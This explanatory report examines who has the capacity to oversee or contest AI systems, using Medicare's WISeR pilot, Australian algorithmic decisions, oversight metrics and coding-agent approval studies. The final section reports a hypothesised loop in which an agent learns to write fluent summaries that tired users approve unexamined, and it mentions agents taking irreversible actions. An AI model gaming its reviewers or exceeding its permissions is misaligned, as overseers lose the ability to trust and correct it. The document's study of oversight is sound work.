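# Who has the capacity to oversee or contest AI systems

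## What it takes to oversee or contest an AI system

People oversee an AI system when they watch what it does and step in if something goes wrong. They contest it when they challenge a result and demand a change. Governments and companies count on both as safeguards. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of every system that the Act classes as high-risk. Such rules only work if the people involved can do the job. That depends on what they can see, how much time, training and money they have, what they have the power to change and who will back them up, all of which vary widely from person to person.

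### One refusal, and who could have caught it

At the start of 2026, the agency that runs Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, began to review over a dozen procedures before doctors could use them in Washington and five other states, as Fu reported in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* (2026). For this pilot, called WISeR, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) hired six technology companies to check doctors' requests with the help of AI. Doctors for Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old Medicare patient in Seattle, requested approval for a treatment three times, sending more documents with the second request, and were refused each time. Magnuson found out about the AI only at the third refusal, according to Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*.

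Science Focus puts the decision down to AI and not a person. CMS's position, in the summary of the law firm Crowell's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), is that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay. The two accounts nearly meet if a clinician signs whatever the software suggests. And three refusals don't prove an error. But suppose there was one. Several people stood near enough to catch it:

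- The reviewer, an employee of the operator with the job of checking the system's outputs. (The operator is the organisation that puts an AI system to use; EU law calls it a "deployer".) Here that is the clinician who, on CMS's account, has the last word.
- The affected person, meaning someone about whom an AI system makes or informs a decision, whether or not they ever use it. That is Magnuson. He would be a user, a person who uses an AI system for their own tasks, only if he did something like asking a chatbot to draft his appeal.
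- His advisers. The doctors argued for him, and an intermediary might have joined them: a lawyer, union, charity or campaign group that contests on behalf of affected people.
- An auditor, a person or body that examines an AI system against stated criteria and reports the result. The nearest thing in this case is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It determined in May that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before launching it. That finding concerns procedure, and it would stand even if every refusal were medically sound.
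- A regulator, a public body with legal power to set rules for operators and enforce them. CMS fills this role towards the companies it hired, which is awkward, since the programme is its own.

### Oversight, contestation and audit

Oversight means monitoring an AI system and intervening when its behaviour or outputs create a risk. The operator normally assigns someone to do it. It can happen before a decision takes effect, as when a clinician reads a draft refusal; while the system runs; or weeks later, as when someone checks a month's refusals for a pattern.

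Contesting an AI system means challenging it or one of its decisions by making an explicit demand to those responsible. This usually happens after a decision, though a union can object to a system before an employer starts using it. The affected person or an intermediary has to start the challenge, so they must first learn that there is something to contest. Magnuson's doctors were already disputing refusals before Magnuson knew that software had a part in them.

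An audit can take place before a system launches, at regular intervals, or after a scandal. The operator may commission it, a law may require it, or outsiders may do it uninvited. Auditors tend to examine a whole system or a sample of its decisions and then produce a report, so even an audit that finds serious faults can leave all of the system's past refusals in place.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a "deliberate" activity by people who aim to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. They are effective if they make harm less likely and less severe. The word "deliberate" excludes a patient who happens to spot a mistake, because nobody gave him the role,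 the training or a place in the organisation from which to act.

Gaube and colleagues also argue that oversight often needs at least three layers. In the real-time layer, someone corrects or stops individual outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist fixes an error in one patient's AI-generated report. In the systemic layer, people look at many cases together and change the system or how staff use it. For example, a designer might notice that a model's accuracy is drifting and retrain it. In the compliance layer, someone enforces legal and contractual duties, such as a hospital compliance officer who uses patients' reports to order retraining.

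Each layer shows things that the others don't. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, worked out from CMS's records that two of the WISeR companies refused over 20,000 requests in the programme's first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. A clinician reviewing a single file can't see that, while someone looking at Virtix's refusal rate can't tell whether Magnuson needed his treatment. CMS acted in the compliance layer by requiring a corrective action plan from Virtix.

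### The resources, and why they don't add up

Anyone who oversees or contests an AI system needs the same few resources, the most obvious being access to information. Critics of WISeR, Medicare's AI prior authorization pilot, complain that the companies' tools are proprietary and that doctors can't tell how the software evaluates a claim, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. EFF had to sue in March 2026 to get the contracts, status reports and complaints. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) introduces the roughly 1,000 pages that EFF published in September.

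A reviewer needs time to examine each file, usually measured in minutes, while a patient needs time for a WISeR appeal, which can take weeks. Expertise includes knowledge of the subject, in this case medicine, and of how AI systems fail. It is of little use without attention, because specialists who have stopped looking closely don't catch errors. Money pays for lawyers, skilled staff, and the computing power needed to test a model or analyse its results in bulk. Authority is the power to change the outcome, for example by reversing a refusal or halting the system.

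Social support, which is easier to overlook, includes colleagues to ask, advisers who know the procedure, and protection from retaliation for those who object. Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. A reviewer under such a target needs a manager who allows slower work.

Plenty of one resource can partly make up for a lack of another. Money buys other people's time and expertise, and experts need less time to review a file. But in WISeR, this substitution often fails. Doctors at the University of Washington who regularly give epidural steroid injections, one of the procedures on the list, have seen the programme refuse them to several patients. These doctors have the expertise but no authority over the payment. EFF had the money and legal skill to extract the records, but that took half a year, a long wait for a patient in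 pain, and EFF can't reverse a refusal either.

Data and computing power aren't always enough to oversee an AI system. Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University, whose work TechTarget describes, used a dataset covering 310 million patient records. They found that volumes of the targeted procedures had dropped by about 20% in the six states compared with other states. They couldn't establish whether the missing procedures were waste or care that people needed. More computing power wouldn't settle this, because it depends on the medical facts of individual cases.

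The reviewer, who has a clinical licence and the final say, seems to come closest to having everything needed to oversee or contest an AI system. Critics doubt that this is enough because they expect clinicians, especially those with heavy workloads, to show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead them to reject it.

Even a well-supplied group has to choose how to use its resources. In *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare*, Osman, Paul and Weil (2025) studied automated eligibility decisions for home care under Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Legal advocates in these cases spend so much time appealing individual refusals that they have little left to fight the underlying policy.

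### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer an account of why the resources don't substitute for one another. A person's oversight is effective, they propose, if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the person can establish a sufficient causal connection to the part of the world that matters, which here means the system or its effects.
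- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would lead to.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that anybody's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, and gives other people's interests their due weight.

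Oversight is ineffective if any of the four conditions is entirely missing, however well the others are met. When all four are met to some extent, effectiveness is a matter of degree. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" vague because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts of power and knowledge. That is sensible, but it means an operator can't tell from the definition alone when a reviewer has enough.

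The first condition fails in Australia, where an algorithm has set the level of funding for older people who need care at home since late 2025. The Australian National Audit Office describes the algorithm as rules-based, meaning that it applies fixed rules and doesn't learn from data, but the problem for the people around it is the same. A trained assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers. The algorithm then decides eligibility, funding and priority, and the assessor isn't allowed to override the result, even if it looks clinically wrong. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) mentions a family whose mother has a progressive neurological disease and was given a waiting time of ten to eleven months. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, called for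 a change in the law to let assessors override the algorithm. His inquiry established that assessors, who are often best placed to notice the algorithm's errors, can do nothing about them, but it did not measure how often those errors occur.

Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to work, such as a disconnected stop button. An interview with a professional who can't change the outcome comes close to one. Lack of power may also weaken the other conditions. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. The experiment doesn't show that they performed worse, but an overseer who feels ignorant and uninvolved is unlikely to check the system carefully.

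Training and better screens do less for good intentions than for the other three conditions. Sterz and colleagues worry about role conflicts, as when the manager who must fill a post with the best candidates is also the one who should catch unfairness in the hiring software. In WISeR, the company itself would have the conflict. EFF says the companies can keep up to 20% of the savings from care they refuse, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. EFF also found in the programme's reporting guide that a low quality score cuts their payments by only 5–10%. A clinician who approves more is therefore working against the employer's interest, though this doesn't prove that any clinician refused care for money. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which ties the four conditions to research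 on job design, suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, but acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, so effectiveness amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If a reviewer had no real power or couldn't have known, the failure therefore belongs to whoever designed the job, and an operator that blames its "human in the loop" is blaming the wrong person. One weakness of the definition is that it considers overseers individually, while in an organisation one person may have the knowledge and another the authority. This is why Gaube and colleagues strongly emphasise clear roles and communication between layers.

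### Capacity, demand and the gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the capacity to oversee AI from the oversight actually achieved. The paper covers companies that use AI to do AI research, but the distinction applies in other settings too. Oversight capacity consists of understanding the system and having the time, tools, access and authority to act on that understanding. Oversight demand is the amount of oversight a system needs, given its volume, difficulty and stakes. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved.

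If D is the demand for oversight, A the oversight achieved and C the capacity for oversight, then the gap is D − A. A cannot exceed C, so the gap is at least D − C. Adding capacity lowers this minimum but doesn't guarantee a smaller gap, because an organisation may leave capacity unused to save money or through negligence, as Chan and colleagues note.

Australia's employment department first failed to notice that an automated system was cancelling job seekers' payments unlawfully, then was slow to stop it. In 2022 a change in the law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a job seeker's income support, but nobody built that step into the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that the error went unnoticed from April 2022 until September 2023, when outside lawyers raised it while advising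 the department on something else. For those 17 months the department had the authority to stop the cancellations but didn't know that it should. After it found out, it took almost ten more months to pause them. It seems to have had the capacity to act sooner, although it may have spent some of that time working out what the law required.

The demand for oversight also changes. AI systems can produce work faster than people can, which leaves more to check per hour. Agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human input between steps) make this problem worse. More reliable systems would need less checking, and AI tools might help people check. How much oversight a system needs is partly a question of values, since checking costs money and slows things down. Chan and colleagues avoid this question by tracking changes in demand without setting its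 absolute level. People disagree about that level in WISeR, where a company that earns a share of the savings is unlikely to choose the same level as a patient waiting for an injection.

### Who has to answer to whom

Contestation also depends on accountability, because a complaint achieves little if nobody has to answer it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the political scientist Mark Bovens, gives the standard account. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences must be possible but need not occur, and they may be fines or something as informal as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras.

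By this test, publishing information isn't enough. EFF's 1,000 pages give a forum evidence to use, but someone still has to question CMS and be able to act on its answers. Magnuson appeared with Suzan DelBene, a member of Congress from Washington state, at a news conference about the programme; CMS did not immediately respond to the reporter's questions. Congress could compel more from CMS, and DelBene has sponsored a bill to roll the programme back. An affected person is rarely a forum himself, so he needs access to one that has its own resources to establish facts and judge the reasons it is given.

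Bovens observes that ombudsmen and many audit offices can expose bad administration and suggest improvements but usually can't enforce them, so they depend on a parliament to put pressure on ministers. In the Australian aged care inquiry, the Ombudsman made ten recommendations. The responsible ministers replied that the government would consider his report carefully and that an independent review of the assessments would appear in the first half of 2027. The assessors can't override the algorithm until the law changes.

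## How the capacity to oversee is measured

The gap between the oversight a system needs and the oversight it gets is easier to define than to measure. In practice, people use proxies: the minutes reviewers have for each case, the number of known faults they catch, their scores on a test of AI knowledge, or the number of safeguards their organisation can list. Only the number of faults caught comes close to measuring the oversight achieved. The other proxies measure capacity, or things that people expect to produce it.

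### Workload

The simplest calculation multiplies the number of outputs by the time a proper check takes, then compares the result with the time reviewers have. For example, if an insurer's AI system decides 600 claims a day and each needs a 4-minute check, checking them all takes 40 hours. Three reviewers with 6 productive hours each have 18 hours between them. They can check 45% of the claims properly and ignore the rest, or spend 1.8 minutes on each claim. The insurer would need seven reviewers to check every claim properly.

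*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the limit on oversight as V × L ≤ C, where V is the volume of outputs, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. The coverage ratio is C/(V × L), here 18/40. When the ratio is below one, reviewers must skip some outputs or check each less thoroughly.

In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many still tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

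The result depends heavily on the chosen value of L. The insurer could cut its daily shortage from 22 hours to 2 just by declaring that 2 minutes per claim is enough (20 hours needed, 18 available). An average can also obscure how much work some claims need. Naito divides L into triage (working out what kind of statement it is, and so which standard applies), judgement (deciding whether it meets the standard) and response (acting on that decision). Suppose that 30 of the 600 claims need correcting, and that each correction takes 20 minutes on top of the check. This adds 10 hours and lowers coverage from 45% to 36%. Because corrections take extra time, a hurried reviewer also has a reason to find nothing wrong.

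Some evidence suggests that the time reviewers have for each case affects how well they review it. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

If the insurer hires its seven reviewers and claims grow by 30% a year, the reviewers will fall behind in about ten weeks. Doubling their number would delay this by 2.6 years. In general, multiplying capacity by k delays the shortfall by ln k / ln(1 + g) years, where g is the annual growth rate and capacity otherwise stays fixed. Naito presents the constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

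Even an accurate workload figure doesn't show how reviewers use their time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model checked AI-written drafts, some of which contained one wrong figure. With one lookup, the model found the error 32% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. With nine lookups, it found every error. People may search differently, but the value of their review time also depends on what they choose to check.

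### Detection

Researchers study whether reviewers catch faults using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs. Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers gather cues until they have enough evidence to intervene. Overseers can fail because the cues aren't available, or because they don't notice them or misread them.

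The calculation starts from the reviewer's hit rate, which is the share of faulty outputs they flag, and their false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound outputs they flag. Suppose a reviewer with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% sees 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are faulty. The reviewer catches 30 faults, misses 20 and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 sound outputs.

Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two rates:

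d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(10%) is about −1.28, so d' is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5. A d' of 0 would mean the reviewer flags sound outputs as often as faulty ones.

The share of outputs a reviewer judges correctly is a poor measure of the capacity to oversee. In this example the reviewer is right about 88.5% of the outputs, while a reviewer who flagged nothing would be right about 95% of them. The hit rate alone is no better, since a reviewer who flags everything scores 100%.

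Sensitivity also has to be kept apart from the threshold, meaning how much evidence a reviewer wants before stepping in. The usual measure is c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which is higher for people who are slower to intervene. These three invented reviewers all have a d' of about 1.5:

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | c | Faults caught (of 50) | Sound outputs overridden (of 950) |
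|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 30% | 2% | 1.3 | 15 | 19 |
| Middling | 60% | 10% | 0.5 | 30 | 95 |
| Eager | 90% | 40% | −0.5 | 45 | 380 |

Which of the three reviewers an operator should want depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If overriding a sound output does as much harm as letting a faulty one through, all three make things worse. The middling reviewer becomes worth having when a missed fault does more than about three times as much harm as a needless override. Training might raise d', whereas a manager can move the threshold just by complaining about delays. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that an AI system's recommendation can also move the threshold, changing how much evidence an analyst considers sufficient and so which errors the analyst makes.

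Studies define a hit differently, so readers who compare them need to check the definition. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines a hit as accepting correct advice after first disagreeing with it, which is close to the reverse of the definition used here.

### Planted faults and rare ones

Both rates require someone to know which outputs are faulty, and in ordinary work nobody does. If the AI gets 5% of the insurer's 600 daily claims wrong, there are 30 faults. Reviewers check 45% of the claims. If they catch 60% of the faults in those, they find about 8, and the other 22 get through. The insurer knows only about the 8. If that number falls next month, the AI may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking carefully.

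Testers can measure how well reviewers find errors by planting some in known places. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and had AI models and two commercial AI review tools review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. These reviewers were AI systems, but people may well find omissions hard to spot too, since nothing on the page looks wrong.

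Litvak did not measure false positives, so nobody can calculate d' from these results, and a tool that flagged every sentence might have scored 100. The planted errors also may not resemble those in real papers. Tests of human reviewers have the same problem, because testers plant faults they can think of, and the most damaging faults may be ones nobody expected.

It is even harder to measure how well reviewers catch rare errors. If they catch 60% of the faults in a test with 50 faults, the result is compatible with a true rate of roughly 46% to 74%. If they catch three out of five, the range is about 15% to 95%. When one output in 1,000 is faulty, a tester who wants 50 naturally occurring faults needs 50,000 outputs. At 4 minutes each, reviewing them would take the insurer's three reviewers 185 working days.

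Small tests can also make d' impossible to calculate. A reviewer who catches all five planted faults has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of cases, so five out of five becomes 5.5/6, or 92%. This makes d' calculable but adds no information about the reviewer. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this remedy when measuring how well people tell AI teammates from human ones.

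Planting more faults solves the numerical problem but changes reviewers' behaviour, because people look harder when there is more to find. Naito cites earlier research which found that people disproportionately miss rare errors. *Counting the Bandages* shows that the effect can be sharp, at least for an AI reviewer. Its instructions said that each lookup took 3 minutes and that a missed error would lose 10 hours, so checking all nine lines (27 minutes) would save time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When told the true error rate, the model almost always checked either nothing or everything, and it switched near the break-even point. Testing it only at a high error rate would have made it look thorough.

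Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effectiveness. Handover means that a person takes control safely when the system fails. Error detection means finding bad outputs and deciding whether to override them. Synergy means that people and AI together do better than either alone, which requires reviewers to leave good outputs untouched. A detection test mostly addresses the second level. A high d' doesn't guarantee synergy, as the table shows, and it doesn't measure whether an override takes effect.

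### Knowledge tests and self-ratings

AI literacy is, roughly, knowing enough about AI to use it sensibly and judge what it produces. To measure it, researchers either ask people to rate themselves, for example by agreeing or disagreeing with "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks", or test them with questions that have right answers. Self-rating has been much more common. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) summarises a 2024 review in which 13 of the 16 scales relied on it.

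For *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had 288 Taiwanese teachers rate their own AI literacy and take a test of it. One test question was about "temperature", a chatbot setting that makes answers more varied when it is high. Teachers had to pick the classroom task that called for a high temperature, which was brainstorming. Correlations between self-ratings and test scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation most relevant to oversight, between teachers' ratings of their ability to evaluate AI and their test scores on evaluating its capabilities, was 0.10. A statistical analysis placed 43 teachers in a group that overestimated its competence and 59 in a group that underestimated it.

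Other validation studies, most of them collected by Verí, have similar results. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) introduced AICOS, a test for adults with a short version, AICOS-S. The Hornberger test was designed for higher education.

| Test | People tested | Correlation with self-rating | Correlation with another knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AICOS (51 questions) | 514 German-speaking adults | 0.04 | 0.58 |
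| AICOS-S (12 questions) | 2,131 German-speaking adults | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Hornberger test | 120 German-speaking adults | 0.21 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues' test | 288 Taiwanese teachers | 0.07 to 0.24 | – |

Scores on the knowledge tests correlate fairly well with each other but hardly at all with people's self-ratings. Verí pooled the three German-language results and found a correlation of 0.055 between test scores and self-ratings, with a 95% interval from −0.047 to 0.156. All three results come from one research programme and use versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, so they can't establish the figure for people in general. They still give an operator reason to be wary of choosing reviewers by asking who feels confident.

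Some self-reports match performance more closely. The Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, which its developers tested on 1,341 people in six studies, covers checking habits and the motivation behind them. According to Verí, people with higher scores verified claims in more varied ways and judged them more accurately in a fact-checking task. Perhaps people describe their habits more accurately than they rate their abilities. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), participants who reported higher AI literacy were better at judging AI-generated videos, but they also overrated their performance.

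Overconfidence can make people trust AI too little as well as too much. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice that they should have accepted. In a review job, this would cause false alarms.

Even a good test of AI knowledge doesn't directly measure the ability to oversee AI. GLAT, a 20-question test of generative AI literacy, predicted how well students did on tasks with AI better than their self-rated skill with ChatGPT did. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), one test correlated with performance on two of the tasks in a competition, while a more knowledge-based test better predicted how people did when they had to explain their choices. Neither result shows how well a reviewer performs after checking hundreds of claims in a day. Verí found no validated test of all the skills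 involved in supervising an agent, which include granting it only the permissions it needs and distinguishing its claim to have finished from evidence that it has.

### Scores for organisations and systems

Some instruments score the organisation or the system instead of the person. A readiness index rates how prepared an organisation or country is for AI, typically by adding points for things like a strategy, trained staff and a governance committee. A contestability score rates how easily people can challenge a system's decisions. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024) has questions for this purpose about how people can contest a decision, how it is reviewed and how transparent the review process is. It also notes that most responsible-AI frameworks don't explicitly include contestability.

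Adding up points is the wrong way to score oversight. Suppose an operator gets one point for each of ten safeguards. It has nine, including training, documentation and an appeals address, but no rule that lets reviewers override the system. It scores 90%, even though its reviewers, like the assessors in Australian aged care, can't change any decision. If oversight fails whenever power, knowledge, self-control or good intentions are entirely missing, the score should reflect the weakest element. Verí suggests rules of this kind for testing individuals, so that a high knowledge score can't make up for giving an AI system write access during a read-only task.

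It is unclear whether any contestability or readiness score predicts how many errors an organisation finds or how much harm it prevents. To find out, researchers would need to score a few dozen organisations, plant the same faults in each one's workload and check whether the high scorers caught more. Appeal and overturn rates measure outcomes more directly, although they depend on who appeals.

Gaube and colleagues tested a template that describes an operator's oversight without reducing it to a score. They applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, writing down who decides what revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The trials tested whether the template was practical, but not whether it reduced bad decisions.

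### Resources and results

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Head counts, written policies and training certificates don't show such an impact. A head count gives an upper limit on review hours, and a policy describes what should happen. A certificate shows that someone attended a course, but courses vary in their effects. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that one course improved how students managed their use of a language model. It also cites a 2025 preprint in which, according to its title, a short course did not reduce over-reliance on wrong ChatGPT recommendations.

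Checklists are popular because their items are easy to verify. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a hypothetical checklist for Article 14 of the AI Act: the overseer has been warned about automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button. An auditor could check all of this in an afternoon. The alternative is to have overseers monitor the system for a set period and record whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions they should. This test requires people who know how to run such studies, its findings may not carry over to another workplace, and the operator might have to repeat it whenever the system or the staff change. Chan and colleagues similarly rate retrospective studies of effectiveness as the most demanding way for AI companies to track their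 own oversight.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for instance by testing empirically where a checklist gives no clear answer. That rule would miss the problem at the insurer with three reviewers. The insurer can show three trained employees, three certificates and a policy that a person checks every claim. The checklist would give a clear answer, so nobody would run the test that shows 22 faults a day getting through.

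## Users who supervise AI assistants and agents

Users of AI assistants and agents have to check outputs, like the three people the insurer in the last section pays to do so, but nobody appoints them to the job. Chatbot users have to judge the answers they get, and people who give tasks to agents also have to judge what the agent does along the way, because it may delete something before it reports back. Most of the evidence on how users cope comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale.

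### One task from start to finish

Suppose the office manager of a charity asks an agent to merge the duplicate entries in a list of 8,000 donors.

Her instruction has to define a duplicate. If she tells the agent to merge entries with the same name and address, it will combine a father and son who share both. To get this right, she needs to know the donors, but she doesn't need to know how to program. Users make most planning decisions like this one. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. An AI model estimated these shares from the transcripts. The manager's agent would also settle most of the details, and she might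 object to some of them if she knew.

She then has to decide what the agent may access. It needs the donor list, but not the payroll folder on the same drive or permission to send email. Narrow permissions limit the damage even if she stops paying attention later. But to set them, she has to predict what the task will require and understand what each permission allows. Programmers often grant far more than they need to. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Anthropic puts rules that allow any command at 5%, and rules such as "any Python command" at another 43%. The latter are nearly as broad, since a Python program can do almost anything.

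The manager could follow the agent's log while it works, but few people can read as fast as an agent writes. Claude Code writes 2,400 words per turn on average, which takes about ten minutes to read. The median turn lasts around 45 seconds, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The comparison is loose because the word count is a mean and the duration is a median from a different dataset.

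The agent sometimes asks the user whether it may run a command. To answer well, she must know what the command does in general and what it would do to this list. If she can't read the command, she can only decide whether she wants the agent to continue.

At the end, the agent reports that it has merged 600 pairs. If 3% of the merges are wrong, there are 18 mistakes. If she opens 30 pairs at random, she has about a 60% chance of seeing at least one of them.

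She can undo a bad merge only if someone copied the list beforehand. Programmers usually have software that stores earlier versions of their code, but an agent can still discard work they haven't saved to it. Nobody can recall an email to a donor. In a sample of about a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers run, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Agents take so many actions that even this small share can add up to many irreversible ones.

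### Approval prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This figure alone can't establish that people stop reading the prompts after facing many of them, though it is often cited as evidence of such "approval fatigue". A perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless.

To test whether users catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had an outside vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's "auto mode", in which an AI classifier checks each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so having them review what it allowed would have helped very little.

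Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but it may also reflect that people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt more often, since Anthropic doesn't report assigning testers at random to early or late prompts.

The results call for caution for other reasons too. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default for most individual and team plans. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked, so readers can't calculate d' for either.

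Still, a catch rate of 13.6% is so low that the approval prompt is a poor safeguard unless these problems are very large. People seem to engage more when they understand the question. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, although some of those rejections will reflect a change of mind rather than a fault in the plan.

### Fewer checks as users gain experience

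In Anthropic's usage data from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones.

Anthropic interprets this as users changing how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's own staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A drop in interventions is desirable if the agent is making fewer mistakes.

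The figures could also mean that people get tired of prompts, turn them off and mostly stop watching. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the rise in interruptions in the same figures, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Many interruptions also aren't oversight. About 32% supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happen because the agent is slow, stuck or doing too much. If these shares are the same at every level of experience, new users correct the agent or fill in context in under 2% of turns and experienced users in about 3%.

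People also seem to be less involved where mistakes are harder to spot. In the data from Anthropic's customers, people had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic considers these figures upper bounds.

The interruption data are evidence against the idea that experienced users stop supervising entirely, but they don't measure whether those users interrupt at the right moments. Users who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may give it harder tasks that need more input. A better test would plant the same faults in the tool's work for users who approve each step and users who don't, then compare how many faults each group catches before damage is done.

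### Do agents push people out of the loop?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem is more fundamental than badly designed prompts, and that "oversight degrades the overseer".

They argue that the user has two roles. The donor-list manager wants clean records, but she also has to guard against the agent that is cleaning them. To do this, she needs a mental model of what the agent is trying to do, how far it has got and why it took its last step. The information for this is spread over reasoning logs, plans and calls to other software, and it arrives faster than she can read it. Under that load, people make quick judgements. They accept suggestions too readily (automation bias) and drift towards an answer they have seen before forming their own (anchoring). Over time they also lose the skills they would need to take over.

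Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If a company trains or evaluates its agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve anything that reads fluently, the agent may get better at producing confident-sounding summaries that nobody examines.

The paper reports no new data, and the strength of the research it cites varies a lot from step to step. The claim that people monitor automation badly draws on decades of work, going back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". For agents, Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2026 study, co-written by Passi, in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. For approval fatigue, they cite a post by Anthropic, a working paper on "AI agent traps", a website with an anonymous author, and a study of boredom among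 people supervising unmanned vehicles. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is more direct evidence. The research on reduced brain connectivity involved people writing essays with a chatbot, which is quite a different task from supervising an agent. They call the feedback loop "potential" and give no example of it in a deployed agent.

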